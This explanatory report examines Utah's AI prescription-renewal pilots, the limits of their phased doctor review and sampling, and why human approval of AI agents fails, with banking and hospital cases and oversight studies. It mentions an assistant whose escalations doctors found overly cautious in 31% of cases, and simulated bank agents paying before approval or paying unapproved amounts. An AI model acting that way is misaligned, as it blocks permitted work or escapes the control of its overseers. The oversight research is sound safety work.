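A clinician judged that 48.3% of the system's failures would have caused no harm if somebody had followed its recommendation without checking, and 43.5% only mild harm. One, an instruction to stop a heart drug immediately, could have caused severe harm. An assistant can also repeat the same oversight in more patients than any single doctor treats. If it has no access to prescriptions from a particular heart clinic, it will miss spironolactone in every patient to whom that clinic prescribes it.

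### What a written case cannot show

Written cases test what a model does with the facts but not whether it would have found them, because whoever wrote the case has already decided which facts matter and collected them in one place. Wu and colleagues also added details where the original consultation was too sparse to judge. A written version of the lisinopril case would have to either mention the spironolactone, which would give the model the one fact the assistant lacked, or leave it out, in which case the graders might not see the danger either.

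Real records solve only part of this problem. The clinician who checked the system in Normand and colleagues' study had the same coded entries as the system, so neither could detect a drug missing from them. The clinician also saw the system's answers before forming a view, which probably made agreement more likely.

Written cases can also make an assistant look worse than it would be in practice. Researchers choose difficult patients, while most renewals are routine, and a pharmacist or the patient may catch a mistake before it does harm. Tests on written cases can't measure the net effect of these differences, because no patient takes the medicine. To measure it, researchers would have to compare the blood tests and hospital admissions of patients whose medicines an assistant renewed with those of similar patients whose doctors renewed them.

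## The Utah trials of AI prescribing

Utah's pilot with Doctronic is the first state-approved programme in the United States in which an AI system legally takes part in decisions to renew prescriptions, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). For at least the first seven months, a doctor had to approve every renewal before it went to a pharmacy, although the announcement calls the system autonomous.

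### What the state waived

Technically, neither state nor federal law allows an AI program to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah addressed its own rules through a contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Despite the title, the parties signed it in October 2025. The state's licensing division agreed that, for 12 months, it would take no action when Doctronic's AI renews a prescription without a licence. It promised the same to doctors who are named on these renewals but have had no contact with the patient, which bears on who is legally the prescriber.

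The promise holds only while Doctronic follows its safety plan and keeps to a fixed list of drugs. Patients can still sue, and either the AI office or the company can end the agreement at any time for any reason. Utah can't waive federal law, so the pilot also depends on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

Doctronic must send the AI office a monthly report on how many requests its system accepted and refused, how often doctors agreed, and what users complained about. It must also report any harm from a renewal "of which Participant becomes aware", so a patient who ends up in hospital and never tells Doctronic may not appear in the reports.

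### How a renewal works

The patient first proves their identity through an outside verification company and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. Doctronic's software reads the name, drug and dose from the photograph, then queries Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacy dispensing records. If Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a doctor licensed in Utah.

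The assistant then interviews the patient about side effects, other medicines, what the drug is for, whether it is working, and whether the patient has had the blood tests needed for the drug. After the interview, it renews the prescription or escalates the case. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists see that the order came from an AI system and can refer it to one of Doctronic's doctors.

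Besides controlled substances, the list of 192 drugs excludes injectable drugs, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, according to a May 6 memorandum from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026). Outside doctors and pharmacists reviewed the list before the launch and had several more drugs removed. Despite the exclusion for laboratory monitoring, the list includes lisinopril, spironolactone, metformin and levothyroxine, four drugs for which doctors usually order periodic blood tests.

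The list would have stopped the constructed methotrexate case, because methotrexate isn't on it. It would have allowed the lisinopril renewal for the woman whose heart clinic had added spironolactone. Surescripts would probably have shown the spironolactone, if her pharmacy reports to the network and the interaction check uses its data as well as her answers. But dispensing records don't contain potassium levels, so the assistant would have had to ask her about blood tests, and she would have had to remember that her last one was 11 months ago.

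### Three phases of review

The agreement reduces the doctors' role in steps.

| Phase | Patients | Review by doctors |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the order goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, after the order has gone |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

In phase two, a doctor can still find every mistake, but perhaps only after the patient has started taking the tablets. In phase three, most renewals get no review at all. Suppose the assistant handles 1,000 renewals a month and gets five of them wrong. A 10% sample would miss all five in about 59% of months, and a 5% sample in about 77%. Over six months, the 10% sample would very probably include at least one mistake. Sampling can expose a persistent fault, but it does little to protect patients who receive faulty renewals before the fault is found.

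The agreement also names the measures Doctronic must track in each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the assistant and, later, how satisfied patients are, but it sets no thresholds for them. State officials have said Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before phase two, which leaves them to decide what counts as consistent.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a weaker second phase, in which the company checks only 10% of cases. The phases may have changed since the signing, because the AI office can amend the plan in writing, or the article may have confused phase two with phase three.

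### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published a data sheet on the first five months. The assistant recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, for reasons such as a need for new lab work, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

Some press accounts report that doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and others report 97%. Both figures are correct. The first doctor to review a renewal agreed with it in 91% of cases. In the other 9%, that doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor reviewed the case. In 97% of all cases, at least one doctor found the renewal appropriate based on the information the assistant had gathered. Doctors judged 69% of the assistant's escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

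Applied to 1,000 requests, the percentages work out roughly as follows.

| Assistant's decision | Doctors' judgement | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First doctor agreed | 655 |
| Renew | First doctor wanted more information, second approved | 43 |
| Renew | Neither approved | 22 |
| Escalate | Escalation appropriate | 193 |
| Escalate | Escalation overly cautious | 87 |

The first doctor therefore agreed with about 85% of all the assistant's decisions, a figure that neither article gives. In most of the disagreements, the doctor found the assistant too cautious, which takes up the patient's time but is unlikely to cause injury. The AI office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. Adam Oskowitz, a Doctronic founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. That would help many of the 87 patients in the table, but unless the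 system also became better at telling cases apart, it would approve some of the 193 as well.

The 97% figure is generous because it counts a renewal as appropriate if either doctor approves it. If two doctors each asked for more information in 9% of cases at random, both would ask in only 0.8%, and the "either doctor" figure would be 99% however good the assistant was. In fact, both doctors withheld approval in 3% of cases, so some of their doubts were probably about the cases themselves. A doubt doesn't mean that the renewal would have hurt anyone, but a missing laboratory result is what made the constructed lisinopril renewal unsafe.

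All the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, so they had a commercial reason to approve. People also tend to accept a machine's recommendation when they see it before making their own judgment. The reviewers judged each case on the information the assistant had collected, so they were unlikely to notice a drug that was missing from both the Surescripts records and the patient's answers. The state has since commissioned an independent evaluation.

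Neither article gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. The pilot was still in phase one after seven months, and phase one covers 250 patients, so the five-month figures probably come from fewer than 250 patients, though some patients renewed two or three drugs. If there were 250 cases, including 180 recommended renewals, the 91% could reflect a true rate from about 86% to 94%.

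Doctronic's proposal to the state cited a more flattering figure, a 99.2% match between its treatment plans and doctors' plans. The figure came from a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, not renewals, and both of Doctronic's chief executives were among its authors.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported that when Doctronic's doctors disagreed with the assistant in the early months, the company rated the risk to the patient as minor to moderate at most. Outside security testers had found weaknesses, but the office concluded that the pilot's safeguards substantially limit the danger to typical users. The office had only anecdotal evidence of benefits, such as round-the-clock service, help in several languages and more thorough medical histories.

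### The licensing board's call for a halt

On April 20, eleven of the fourteen members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter recommending the programme's immediate suspension. They had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They objected on medical grounds that each renewal is a clinical decision, which requires a fresh look at the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Patients who keep renewing without this review, they wrote, may spend months or years on the wrong treatment.

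Officials refused the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Their main reason was that a licensed doctor still reviewed every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They added that several medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. They also noted that the board's role is advisory and complained that its members had written the letter outside a public meeting.

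The officials' reliance on prior review is a good answer to the claim that patients were in immediate danger, but a much weaker answer to the board's main objection, because the pilot aims to remove that review. If renewals need a doctor's judgement, reviewing 250 cases doesn't change that. Even if they don't, the state needs evidence of how the assistant performs without a doctor, and it can get this from phase one only indirectly, by counting the renewals that a doctor would have stopped.

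Other groups sided with the board. The consumer advocacy organisation Public Citizen (2026) objected to treating renewals as low-risk administration, because laboratory work may be overdue or another doctor may have added a drug. The 163,000-member American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. The AI office has since set up a joint working group with the board and invited it to review the pilot's data and help assess new proposals.

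### Whether the assistant needs the patient's record

The AI office's May memorandum addressed one of the critics' more specific complaints, that the assistant can renew a drug without seeing the record from the patient's usual clinic. The office accepts that the record matters. Surescripts shows what a pharmacy dispensed, but a clinic's record may also show kidney function, a new diagnosis, a pregnancy, or a specialist's decision to stop the drug. The office considered three options.

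- **Option A** would require Doctronic to obtain the record, or else give the patient a free video appointment with a doctor, before the assistant could renew anything.
- **Option B** would require Doctronic to recommend one or the other on the first or second visit. A patient could decline both, and Doctronic would record the reason.
- **Option C** would change nothing.

The office recommended Option B. Its strongest argument is that a strict requirement could exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help, since by one estimate 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. The free appointment in Option A would reduce this problem, but only for patients willing to take it.

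The office also argued that other renewals happen with no more information. Telehealth doctors renew drugs for patients whose records they have never seen, and a Utah pharmacist can supply an emergency refill from the pharmacy's own files. But the memorandum also explains why the comparison is incomplete. A pharmacist can talk to the patient in person and may know them, and an emergency doctor can examine them. Old records are also most useful in long-term treatment, which is what the pilot covers.

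The remaining argument was that a full record would add little safety, because the list already leaves out the drugs for which recent results matter most and a doctor reviews every renewal in phase one. The review by doctors is temporary, however, so it can't justify a rule meant to last into phase three. The claim about the list is hard to reconcile with the end of the same memorandum, which proposes new safeguards for drugs still on it:

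- Doctronic should remove flecainide, a heart rhythm drug.
- Patients on the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, or on the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel, should answer questions about bleeding before every refill. They should start with a 30-day supply, see a doctor at about day 90, and have current laboratory results on file.
- Patients on long-term prednisone, a steroid, should see a doctor at day 60 and every three months after that.
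- Patients on chlorthalidone, a water tablet, should have a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill.

These rules are sensible, and the last would catch much of what went wrong in the lisinopril case if it also covered spironolactone and lisinopril, which can disturb the body's salts too. A general rule that the assistant may not renew such drugs without a recent blood test would be a compromise between Options A and B, because it would require one relevant result instead of the whole record.

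The state appears to have acted on at least part of the memorandum. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, an undated set of slides for a meeting with the board, lists improvements to the pilot that include stronger requirements on health records and continuity of care, clearer terms on liability, and the removal of one drug, presumably flecainide.

### The case for removing the doctor

Supporters of autonomous renewal argue that people who stop taking their medicines suffer serious harm, and that trouble renewing a prescription is a common reason for stopping. They also argue that doctors often approve renewals with little review, that an AI system can check at least as carefully, and that patients will get the full benefit only if no doctor has to sign.

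The AI office cites estimates that missed medicines cause about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States and $100 billion to $300 billion in avoidable costs. These totals cover every reason for missing a medicine, including forgetting it, disliking its side effects and being unable to pay for it, so they don't measure how many lives easier renewals could save.

Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, puts the share due to "friction in the system" at about 30%. His examples include having no refills left and being unable to afford the medicine, and the assistant can fix only the first. Utah pharmacists can already supply a 30-day emergency refill of most drugs, or repeat the last quantity, without the prescriber's approval. The assistant's main advantage is therefore for people who have nobody to write the next prescription after that.

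The AI office describes clinics where a covering clinician works through a queue of refill requests with little attention to recent results, though it concedes that precise national data are limited. Both the office and the board may be right, because the board's letter describes what a doctor should do at each renewal and the office describes what often happens. If so, comparing the assistant with an ideal doctor is unfair. But even a hurried clinician can usually open the patient's record when something looks odd, and a clinic could also improve its renewals by having software flag overdue tests.

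There is only indirect evidence that an AI system checks as carefully as a doctor. The system doesn't get tired, and it can ask every patient every question. But the pilot's figures compare its decisions with those of Doctronic's doctors, who saw the same information, not with renewals in ordinary clinics. In laboratory studies, models often overlooked a necessary test, which a hurried doctor is also likely to miss.

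The argument is weakest on whether the doctor's review needs to be removed. Patients in phase one can already request a renewal at midnight, without an appointment or a trip. Full autonomy would save only the wait for a doctor's approval and the cost of that doctor's time. Patients would gain little if approval usually takes an hour, but they may gain a great deal if it takes three days or if Doctronic can't pay enough doctors out of a $4 fee. Published results don't include the waiting time, although Doctronic could measure it now. The AI office has scheduled most measures of benefit for later phases, so it may have to decide whether to relax the review before it knows what patients would gain.

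The case for letting an AI system prepare renewals for a doctor is so far stronger than the case for letting it issue them itself. The case for autonomy would become much stronger if an independent evaluation found that doctors in phase one almost never stopped a dangerous renewal, and that waiting for them led patients to miss doses.

### Nolla, Legion and August AI

Utah expanded the experiment in October 2026. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that the state added pilots for initial acne prescriptions, prescription refills and pelvic floor therapy plans. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that it was also bringing in outside evaluators. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists four companies.

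| Company | What its AI may do | Status by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renew listed drugs for chronic conditions | In phase one when last reported. The original 12 months ended in October, and it is unclear whether the state granted the one extension that the agreement allows. |
| Legion Health | Renew some psychiatric medicines | Authorised, but not started by December 2 |
| Nolla Health | Issue initial prescriptions for acne | Prescribing for some patients |
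| August AI | Probably renew prescriptions | Announced by October, start date unclear |

Nolla's pilot goes further than renewing prescriptions, because an initial prescription requires a diagnosis and no doctor has already chosen the drug. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the one-year pilot covers only acne treatments that patients apply to the skin. A poorly chosen acne cream will usually cause irritation or not work, so the stakes are lower than in renewing a blood thinner, where a mistake can kill. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes the AI as already prescribing for some patients.

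The service starts at $4.99 a month and has three stages of physician review, according to Bruce. The first two reportedly cover 100 and 500 patients, and in the third, doctors review a 10% sample each month. To advance, Nolla reportedly needs 95% agreement between its AI and the doctors, with no serious events. If these reports are right, the state has corrected one weakness of the Doctronic agreement, which has no such thresholds.

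The contract has changed in other ways too. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) starts Nolla's 12 months when patients can use the service, whereas Doctronic's began at signature, more than two months before the public announcement. The agreement also bars Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical harm and requires it to share data with outside auditors whom the AI office has vetted.

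A system could meet a requirement of 95% agreement with doctors without catching any unsuitable patients. If doctors would approve 95% of the people who ask for acne cream, a system that approved everybody would pass. A better test would separately count how many unsuitable patients the system caught. Chance also affects the result, so a system that agrees with doctors in 95 of 100 cases could have a true agreement rate anywhere from about 89% to 98%.

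More pilots may follow. In its slides, the state asks the board for help with about 40 new proposals and outlines possible long-term rules, including a licence that an AI system could earn through a supervised "digital residency". Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, has also called for licensing, TechTarget reported. He argues that medicine standardised doctors' training to protect patients from unproven practitioners, and that AI systems now need common standards too.

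### How much a clean record can prove

The formula for an error-free run of bookkeeping steps, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, also gives the chance of seeing no serious events in *n* cases if an assistant causes one in a proportion *p* of them. To find how high *p* could be after a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives the upper limit of the true rate at 95% confidence.

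| Cases without a serious event | Upper limit | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | Nolla's first stage |
| 250 | 1.2% | Doctronic's phase one |
| 500 | 0.6% | Nolla's second stage |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | Doctronic's phases one and two together |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | Needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |

A clean record over 250 patients therefore rules out a system that seriously harms one patient in 50, but not one that harms one in 100. At that rate, a million renewals would cause 10,000 serious events. The true rate may well be far lower, but the pilot's early phases are too small to distinguish a very safe system from a fairly dangerous one.

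Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases with no events. If one event occurs, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, and about 47,000 cases are needed. If Doctronic had recruited all 250 phase-one patients in its first seven months, it would take 70 years to reach 30,000 at that pace. An autonomous service would grow much faster, so most of the evidence about rare harms will have to come from patients whose renewals no doctor has checked in advance.

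The formula also assumes that somebody notices every event. If only half of the serious events reach the AI office, the limit for 250 patients doubles to 2.4%. Some harms take months to appear, so a patient shouldn't count as free of events on the day the tablets arrive. Doctors can stop a bad renewal in phase one, so the 3% of recommended renewals that neither doctor approved is stronger evidence about the assistant alone than a clean record in that phase.

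Combining the results for all the drugs can hide a problem with one of them. With 250 patients and 192 drugs, some drugs may have no patients. If ten patients renewed apixaban without trouble, its true rate of serious events could still be as high as 26%. This figure comes from the exact formula, because 3/*n* is too rough for so few cases. The AI office's plan for extra checks on blood thinners is therefore more useful than a good average across the whole list.

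The cases in the total also have to come from the same system. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy who now sits on the state's advisory group, warned in a commentary quoted by TechTarget that vendors may significantly change a tool after it is adopted without facing the same scrutiny again. Doctronic's agreement provides for continual updates and doesn't require phase one to restart after any of them. If the company replaces the underlying model or tunes it to escalate less often, the earlier cases will have come from a system that patients no longer use.

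## Human approval and when it fails

The usual safeguard against an AI agent's mistakes is to require a person's approval before the agent acts. Meta and OpenAI rely on this for purchases, and Utah has relied on doctors to approve prescription renewals. But in cases that involved no AI agent, people have approved a payment more than a hundred times too large and an antibiotic dose 38 times too high. Experiments on people who supervise agents have found similar lapses.

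### Four kinds of oversight

| Form | What the human does | What happens to a wrong payment |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Agrees to each action before it takes effect | The reviewer can stop it while the money is still in the account. |
| Later review of every case | Checks each action after it has taken effect | The reviewer can find it, but the firm has to ask for the money back. |
| Later review of a sample | Checks some of the actions afterwards | The firm may never find it, though it will probably find a fault that keeps recurring. |
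| Monitoring with power to halt | Watches the agent's activity, usually with automatic alarms, and can stop it | The first wrong payments go out, and the monitor may prevent the rest. |

Utah's agreement with Doctronic moves through the first three of these as the number of patients grows. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* bases the level of oversight an agent needs on the stakes, whether its actions can be reversed, and what its design lets it do. It classes financial transactions as irreversible. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* accepts later review only where staff can easily reverse the actions, there are too many to approve one by one, and unusual ones are reliably flagged. Bank transfers and dispensed medicines don't qualify because they can't be easily reversed, and the guide requires a person to approve every clinical order.

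Monitoring works best against a fault that repeats. A firm might pause its agent automatically if it orders more payments in an hour than it normally does in a week. Staff then need to know who may restart the agent and how work continues in the meantime, and *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* recommends rehearsing this before an emergency. A single wrong payment of an ordinary size would not trigger the pause, so the main defence against it is still approval beforehand.

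### What approval has to get right

Human approval is meant to prevent harm by having a person recognise and refuse harmful actions. This requires the person to see the action, understand what it will do, have time to check it, be willing to refuse it, and still be able to stop it. If each condition held 90% of the time, given that the earlier ones held, all five would hold only 59% of the time.

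In August 2020, Citibank was handling payments on a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon. It meant to send Revlon's lenders about $8 million in interest but sent them nearly $900 million, almost all of it the bank's own money. According to Judge Jesse Furman's ruling of February 2021, the loan software required staff to enter the payment as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, then direct the principal (the sum borrowed) to an internal account. Directing it there required changing three settings, and staff changed only one.

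Citibank required three people to handle such a payment. A contractor in India entered it, a second contractor checked it, and a Citibank manager in Delaware gave final approval. All three believed the one setting was enough. The software warned them that money would leave the bank, but it didn't show the amount.

In 2013, a 16-year-old boy with a rare genetic disease was in a children's hospital of the University of California, San Francisco, for a routine colonoscopy. He was due one tablet of the antibiotic Septra that evening but received 38½, according to The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016). Robert Wachter, a senior doctor at the hospital, investigated the error for his book *The Digital Doctor*.

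A pharmacist had asked the doctor to change the order to 160 mg, which is one tablet. The doctor typed 160, but the form had kept the unit from her original order, milligrams per kilogram of body weight, Salber reports in *Wachter’s Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT*, a review of the book. The boy weighed about 38.5 kg, so the order came to 38½ tablets.

The hospital required a pharmacist to approve every order before it went from a doctor to a nurse, according to O'Reilly's *The Pharmacist*, a chapter of Wachter's book. The Hospitalist reported that the software flagged the dose repeatedly, but each time a person let it stand because everyone trusted the electronic record. A robot then filled the order. The nurse had doubts, but when she scanned the barcode, it confirmed the dose. Hours later the boy had a seizure and stopped breathing, but he recovered.

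### Seeing an action without understanding it

The three people at Citibank could see the payment but misunderstood what the software would do with it. The warning that money would leave the bank was little help, because the correct payment would also have sent some money out. A warning that showed the total being sent would probably have stopped them.

People who supervise AI agents have difficulty catching errors when nothing looks wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's work was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made a check fail visibly, and sometimes had a defect that passed the checks. Participants readily noticed the visible failures, but they often missed the silent defects and remained highly confident, because they ran generic checks that could not have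 exposed the problem. Some produced evidence of the defect and misread it.

Banks and pharmacies usually accept a wrong payment order or prescription without any error message.

Showing people more of an agent's work may not stop them from approving its mistakes. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), participants used a web-browsing agent that displayed each of its steps. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer, even though the participants worked at a large technology company and knew about agents. In another task, a participant read in the agent's log that it had put three items in a shopping cart and believed this, although the cart contained two.

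The researchers then designed a clearer display, which listed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. Each of the three studies had only 12 participants, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. A duplicate payment can also result from a reasonable-looking process, so an approver who reads only the agent's reasoning may be persuaded.

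### Too many warnings

PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a guide from the US government's patient safety agency, says the doctor who ordered the 38½ tablets had learned from colleagues to "just ignore the alerts". The advice was bad in this case but understandable. The guide cites a hospital where monitors in 66 adult intensive care beds produced more than two million alerts in a month, or 187 per patient per day. Most alerts from prescribing software are clinically unimportant, and people who see many of them stop paying attention to the important ones.

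Doctors override most medication alerts, meaning that they dismiss the warning and continue with the order.

| Review | Studies | Alerts overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* | 23, on many kinds of alert | 46% to 96%, depending on the study |
| *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) | 16, on drug interactions | 90% on average |
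| O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* | 44, on drug interactions | 80% on average |

Overriding a warning about a drug combination may be right if the patient has taken both drugs together for years without trouble. Poly and colleagues found that reviewers judged between 63% and 100% of overrides of allergy alerts appropriate, but between 0% and 95% of overrides of interaction alerts. At one hospital, doctors overrode nearly 340,000 alerts in three years. PSNet reports that nearly all the overrides of allergy and duplicate-drug alerts were appropriate, but most overrides of alerts about kidney function or the patient's age were not. The lisinopril renewal in the constructed case would have depended on this kind of warning.

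It is also unclear how much of this is due to fatigue. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found that only three reported how many overrides were inappropriate. In one study it describes, drug interaction alerts were the kind doctors most often dismissed wrongly, although they dismissed other kinds more often overall. Tired doctors would probably dismiss every kind at similar rates, so these doctors may instead have misjudged how serious the interactions were. Reducing the number of alerts would do little to correct that, but showing the severity more clearly might help.

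Users who repeatedly approve an agent's prompts can stop paying close attention to them, as happens with alerts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes this as "approval fatigue". Good performance by the agent makes it worse. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said of an AI system, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Someone who approves payments may therefore be least careful after months without an error.

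### Willingness to refuse

Nobody at Citibank had doubts, but the nurse in San Francisco did. GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016) reports that she wondered whether the boy was in a research programme, but did not ask the busy head nurse and relied on the barcode scan to resolve her doubt. The scan could confirm only that the tablets matched the order, which was itself wrong.

She was also working on an unfamiliar ward. According to KevinMD's *The Downsides of Automating Health Care* (2015), the hospital mentioned this in its own analysis, along with an overcomplicated ordering program, a busy pharmacy and a culture that may have discouraged staff from questioning authority or the computer. To refuse to give the dose, she would have had to contradict the doctor who ordered it, the pharmacist who approved it and the scanner that confirmed it.

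Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that it can lead people to follow wrong advice or to overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. The size of the effect varies greatly between experiments.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues that found one of the largest effects. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so even they got more than half of these cases wrong. These figures don't predict error rates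 in a clinic, because the suggestions were wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate and didn't come from a real AI product.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in a sample before they saw the AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they moved their estimate to the AI's side of a clinical threshold only 67 times. This corrected a mistake 29 times and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one 38 times, or in about 7% of all assessments. That percentage understates how easily wrong advice misled them, because the 560 assessments include cases in which the AI was right. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent.

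An AI system can also influence people when it shows no prediction. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports a randomised experiment in which 259 clinicians decided how to treat patients with acute respiratory failure. Wrong AI predictions made their decisions less accurate, and withholding those predictions recovered some of the loss. But when predictions were withheld, clinicians left more patients who needed treatment untreated than they did with no AI at all. This effect appeared only among clinicians new to AI. If an agent flags only doubtful cases, a reviewer may likewise take the absence of a flag as reassurance.

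Evidence from ordinary care is more encouraging. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot that helped patients move from primary care to a specialist. To check whether doctors had simply adopted the chatbot's assessments, researchers compared the notes of doctors who had its help with those of doctors who did not, and found them almost indistinguishable. However, the doctors were still examining the patients themselves. Someone approving a queue of renewals has much less information of their own to compare with the machine's.

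### While it can still be stopped

Both approvals came early enough to stop the mistake. The money was still in Citibank's account when the manager approved the payment, and the tablets were still in the cup when the nurse scanned them. A later review would have helped the boy little, since his own symptoms revealed the error.

Citibank's review found the mistake the next day, and the bank asked for the money back. Some lenders returned it, but ten refused to return about $500 million. The district court let them keep it, but an appeals court overturned that decision in September 2022, according to Mayer Brown's *2nd Circ. Gives Citi Win in $500M Revlon Wire Transfer Fight* (2022). Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2020) reports that Citibank settled with the last of them that December, after more than two years of litigation.

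Human approval can also fail if software lets an agent act without a matching approval. In the simulated banks described earlier, some agents paid before approval arrived or paid a different amount from the one approved, and a careful reviewer can't prevent either.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and gets 1% of them wrong. A person reviews each action for 20 seconds before it takes effect.

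| | Reviewer who catches 90% | Reviewer who catches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Errors made by the agent | 100 | 100 |
| Errors stopped | 90 | 50 |
| Errors let through | 10 | 50 |
| Total review time | 56 hours | 56 hours |
| Review time for each error stopped | 37 minutes | 67 minutes |

The 56 hours are about seven full working days spent reviewing requests, 99% of which are fine. That may be worthwhile if a typical error costs thousands of euros, but not if it costs five. Twenty seconds is probably too short to compare an invoice with a bank statement or find an old blood test, so the 90% column is optimistic. If the reviewer also mistakenly refuses 2% of the correct actions, that blocks 198 valid payments or renewals, which is more than the number of errors the agent makes.

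Checking a random 10% afterwards takes under six hours. If a new fault causes seven errors, each has a 90% chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that the sample includes at least one is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. The reviewer also has to recognise the error, so the chance of finding at least one falls to 48% if the reviewer catches 90% of the errors in the sample, and to 30% if the reviewer catches half.

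Agents with similar accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%, a difference of 960 reviews per 10,000 cases. Presumably the second system was better at indicating which of its answers were doubtful.

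### When approval works

Human approval is still useful despite these failures. Pharmacists question wrong prescriptions every day, and Wachter says in UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015) that patients are far safer with computers than without them. The failures suggest that approval should be more independent and better informed, and required for fewer actions instead of a click for every one.

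A reviewer can catch more errors in less time by checking only the riskiest actions. Suppose the reviewer of those 10,000 actions sees only the 200 riskiest, such as large payments to new accounts, and spends five minutes on each. If these include 60 of the 100 errors and the reviewer catches 90% of them, the review stops 54 errors in about 17 hours. The hurried reviewer, who checked every action and caught half the errors, stopped 50 in 56 hours. The other 40 errors are never reviewed, so this approach works only if they are small or automatic limits stop them.

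Hospitals have had some success with fewer, more specific alerts. One medical centre was showing staff an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. After a redesign cut the number by 75%, staff accepted more of the remaining alerts, according to *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports on an alert that warned doctors when a patient's genes would make their body clear certain painkillers slowly. Doctors accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts (63%). The rate stayed between 60% and 66% every year from 2020 to 2024, so doctors did not seem to tire of the alerts. Acceptance ranged from 96% in emergency care to 43% in rheumatology.

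PSNet notes that software developers have been reluctant to remove weak alerts because they fear liability if a patient is harmed without a warning. The same fear may lead companies that sell agents to ask for too many approvals.

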